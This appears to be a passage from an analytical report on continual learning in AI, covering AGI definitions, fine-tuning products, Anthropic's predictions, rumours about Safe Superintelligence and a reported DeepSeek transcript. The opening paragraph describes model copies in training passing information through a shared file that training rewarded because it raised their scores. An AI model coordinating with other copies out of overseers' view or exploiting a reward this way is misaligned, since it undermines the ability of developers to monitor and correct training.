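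Patel describes this as a civilisation and a conspiracy. Thompson thinks those words imply motives that there is no evidence for. In his view, a language model always has to write things down, since even within a single answer it builds on the tokens it has already produced. The incident shows that a shared file can carry information between copies, whether or not anyone intended it as memory. This happened during training, so the weights were also changing. According to Patel, training rewarded the copies for using the message board because it raised their scores. Deleting the messages would not have removed any habit that training had put in the weights.

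### Thompson's reason for withholding the label

In September 2026, after Jensen Huang declared that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, Thompson disagreed because he defines AGI as "AI that learns continuously". Astra's weights don't change in use, so it doesn't meet that definition, and neither does Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

His example is a home server he had recently planned with Claude's help. Fable 5's knowledge ended in January 2026, when computer memory was already expensive but far cheaper than in August. Claude badly misjudged prices and kept advising him to wait, on the grounds that they would surely fall soon.

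A current price list in the context window would have supplied the missing facts, so the example mainly shows that a model needs up-to-date information. The advice to wait is harder to fix. Thompson doesn't say exactly what he told Claude, but if it kept giving that advice after seeing the new prices, its general expectations about the market were out of date, and correcting one figure did not change them. A person who had followed the market since January would have revised many related beliefs together, and listing them all in a note is difficult.

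Thompson then considers whether a model and its harness might together qualify as AGI. On this view, AGI arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, because its notes were a crude memory that simulated continuous learning. He decides that the combination doesn't count as AGI, but adds that this may not matter. He compares biological evolution to slow, permanent learning, speech to a context window, and writing to external memory. Human knowledge grew enormously once people could write, although writing didn't change the brains they were born with.

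Thompson's analogy supports external memory as a way to accumulate knowledge, but the people who read those books could also retain what they learned. An engineering student doesn't have to reread the textbook before every calculation, whereas a frozen model has to read any new text again in each session. The analogy therefore fits knowledge that many readers can share better than skill that one worker builds up.

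He refuses to call Astra AGI because of how he defines AGI, so no benchmark score could change his answer. His remark that the label may not matter is about practice, where he and Lambert largely agree.

### Products whose weights change after release

Some products change weights after release. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, and each adapter takes about as much storage as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. Thinking Machines Lab sells a similar service called Tinker. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes it as a platform for researchers and developers to customise and fine-tune models.

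These services show that changing a model's weights for one customer after release is technically and commercially possible. But this kind of fine-tuning usually depends on a person to choose the examples, start the training and check the result. The model doesn't learn from its work unless someone arranges the training, which was Patel's objection in the case of the laboratory slides.

Cursor goes further by training Cursor Tab on live feedback. The task suits this unusually well because programmers accept or ignore suggestions within moments, many times a day, and the model needs to learn only which edits they want.

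As with the date format, one person's unusual preference would have almost no effect on this shared training. A programmer who makes 1,000 requests a day accounts for only one in 400,000 of Cursor Tab's daily requests. Cursor Tab is therefore good evidence that retraining on use is practical for a narrow, frequent task, but weak evidence about the kind of learning an employee does in the first six months.

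Social media feeds are a much older example. An article in Transformer describes them as AI systems that, in a sense, already learn continuously, because they adjust what they show to each user's interests in real time. A feed can do this by updating weights, a stored profile of the user, or both. Lambert, quoted in the same article, considers the feeds a warning. He thinks a fast, personal feedback loop run by a company could lead to dystopian outcomes, and he would rather companies not offer continual learning to the public under their current incentives.

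General models change much less often. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two Google models among the new releases. The original GPT-6 Astra had come out only in early September. Customers of the leading companies can therefore get new weights every few months even if no model learns while in use.

For general ability, frequent releases are a strong substitute for continual learning. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a model released six months after another would have a horizon about 2.6 times as long. A new employee would have to improve very quickly to match that. The comparison is loose, though, because a longer horizon on METR's tasks is not the same as greater skill at one job.

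A new release is a much worse substitute for local knowledge. It can be better at programming and still have no information about a firm's clients, because those facts were never in its training data. The firm has to supply its files again, and any instructions it tuned to the old model may need changing. Frequent releases don't guarantee current knowledge of the world either. Fable 5's information about memory prices was about seven months old when Thompson planned his server.

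### Two predictions from Anthropic

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer, which quotes both, reports that some people wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others did not.

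Research published at that time gave only limited support for such optimism. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges a network into fast layers that adapt to new information immediately and slow layers that protect what the model already knows. A model built this way, HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. But its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests did not measure whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings.

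Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said the method might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it. Bing Liu thought it probably just made a model forget a little less. He also warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused an error. Karpathy was more hopeful and thought three to five major papers might solve the problem.

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as a satisfying solution. If a frozen model with good external memory is enough, he has a reasonable case. Coding agents can resume work from their notes, and a better harness greatly improved Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. His case is weaker if the solution requires a general model that updates its own weights from each user's work, because no leading product was publicly known to do this by the autumn of 2026. Thompson still described both Claude and Astra as frozen in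 September. Patel had also expected a first version that year.

Amodei's statement is harder to check because he gave no date and did not describe his evidence. More than a year without such a product is weak evidence against it, but a problem can be easier than it looks and still take two years to solve. A company might have a working method and hold it back because of cost or safety. Amodei and Douglas may well have seen unpublished results, but they also work for a company that benefits from confidence in its research.

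### Whether Safe Superintelligence has released a model

In August 2026 several people suggested that Sutskever's company was about to settle the question. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, traces the rumours to three of them:

- Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides, said on a podcast early that month that Safe Superintelligence planned to release its first model in August.
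- Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote on 25 August that he had access to a new model, and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the company.
- Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, wrote later that day that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He described this as an unverified rumour.

Baker's firm has invested in Safe Superintelligence, and 机器之心 reports that Casado's firm, a16z, has too. Baker and Casado could both have had early information, and both would gain if the company's value rose. Readers had to combine Casado's post with Curran's to conclude that Sutskever had a model that learned continually.

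On 26 August the Israeli newspaper Globes, citing Baker, reported that the company intended to launch its first language model by early the next week. It also cited unnamed experts who believed that the model could update its weights in real time while reading a document, without losing information or its safety restraints. A researcher at the University of Toronto had posted that he had tried a model from an unnamed, secretive company. He said that it knew everything he had written in the past 15 years, and he wondered how this was possible.

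Even if his post is accurate, it doesn't show that any weights changed. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day produces about 5.5 million words in 15 years, and a searchable file could easily hold them. Updating weights while reading isn't by itself continual learning in the usual sense. Tandon and colleagues' models did that, but they started each new text from the same weights. To support the larger claim, the company would have to show that its model improved over many sessions and that the improvement disappeared when testers reset the weights.

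Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes he expected a smaller model that would fill a new niche rather than replace the leading models, though he thought it might match them by adapting to each user. He saw no proof that it would be safer, and said constant learning might change it in unexpected ways.

Safe Superintelligence does not appear to have released the model. The August reports remain unconfirmed, and Sutskever had not commented publicly when Globes published its article. In late October, Singh described the company by its goal of building safe superintelligence and its reported $8 billion in funding. Long silences are common among such companies. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 research labs founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product. The rumours are therefore not evidence that anyone has solved continual learning, and the lack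 of a release is only weak evidence that the company's approach has failed.

### The transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder

A transcript of a private investor meeting circulated in China in July 2026. According to the transcript, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, sees continual learning as the next major step in AI. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript.

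Reporters at a Chinese business newspaper obtained a version of the meeting text about 34,000 characters long. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content and dated the meeting to May. DeepSeek had not answered the reporters' questions by publication. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) warns that speech-recognition software transcribed the meeting and an AI system then organised the text. That version doesn't identify the speakers, may contain wrong names and numbers, and had not been checked against a recording.

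Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended a funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. This makes it more likely that some of the remarks are real, but it doesn't confirm the wording of any of them. The *South China Morning Post* also reported that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

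In the version 李 and 温 published, Liang describes progress as a staircase. Chain of thought was the step in 2025 and agents are the step in 2026. Continual learning comes next, then models that develop their own successors, then robots that work in the physical world. He says agents are limited now because they can't learn continually in an effective way. Until they can, companies can make models cheaper, faster and somewhat better, but he doesn't expect a major breakthrough.

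This order is close to Patel's position, but Greenblatt and Kokotajlo expect automated AI research to come first. The transcript describes no experiment that would show which order is right. According to the transcript, Liang also says that a model must be able to learn continually to deserve the name "next generation", which makes part of his claim true by definition.

Asked when a breakthrough might come and what it would require, he gives no date. He says researchers all over the world are working on the problem, and that learning may be a problem with many technical solutions rather than a single technology. If the words are his, the head of a leading Chinese lab thought in May 2026 that continual learning was necessary and unsolved, but he did not commit to changing the weights as the way to achieve it.
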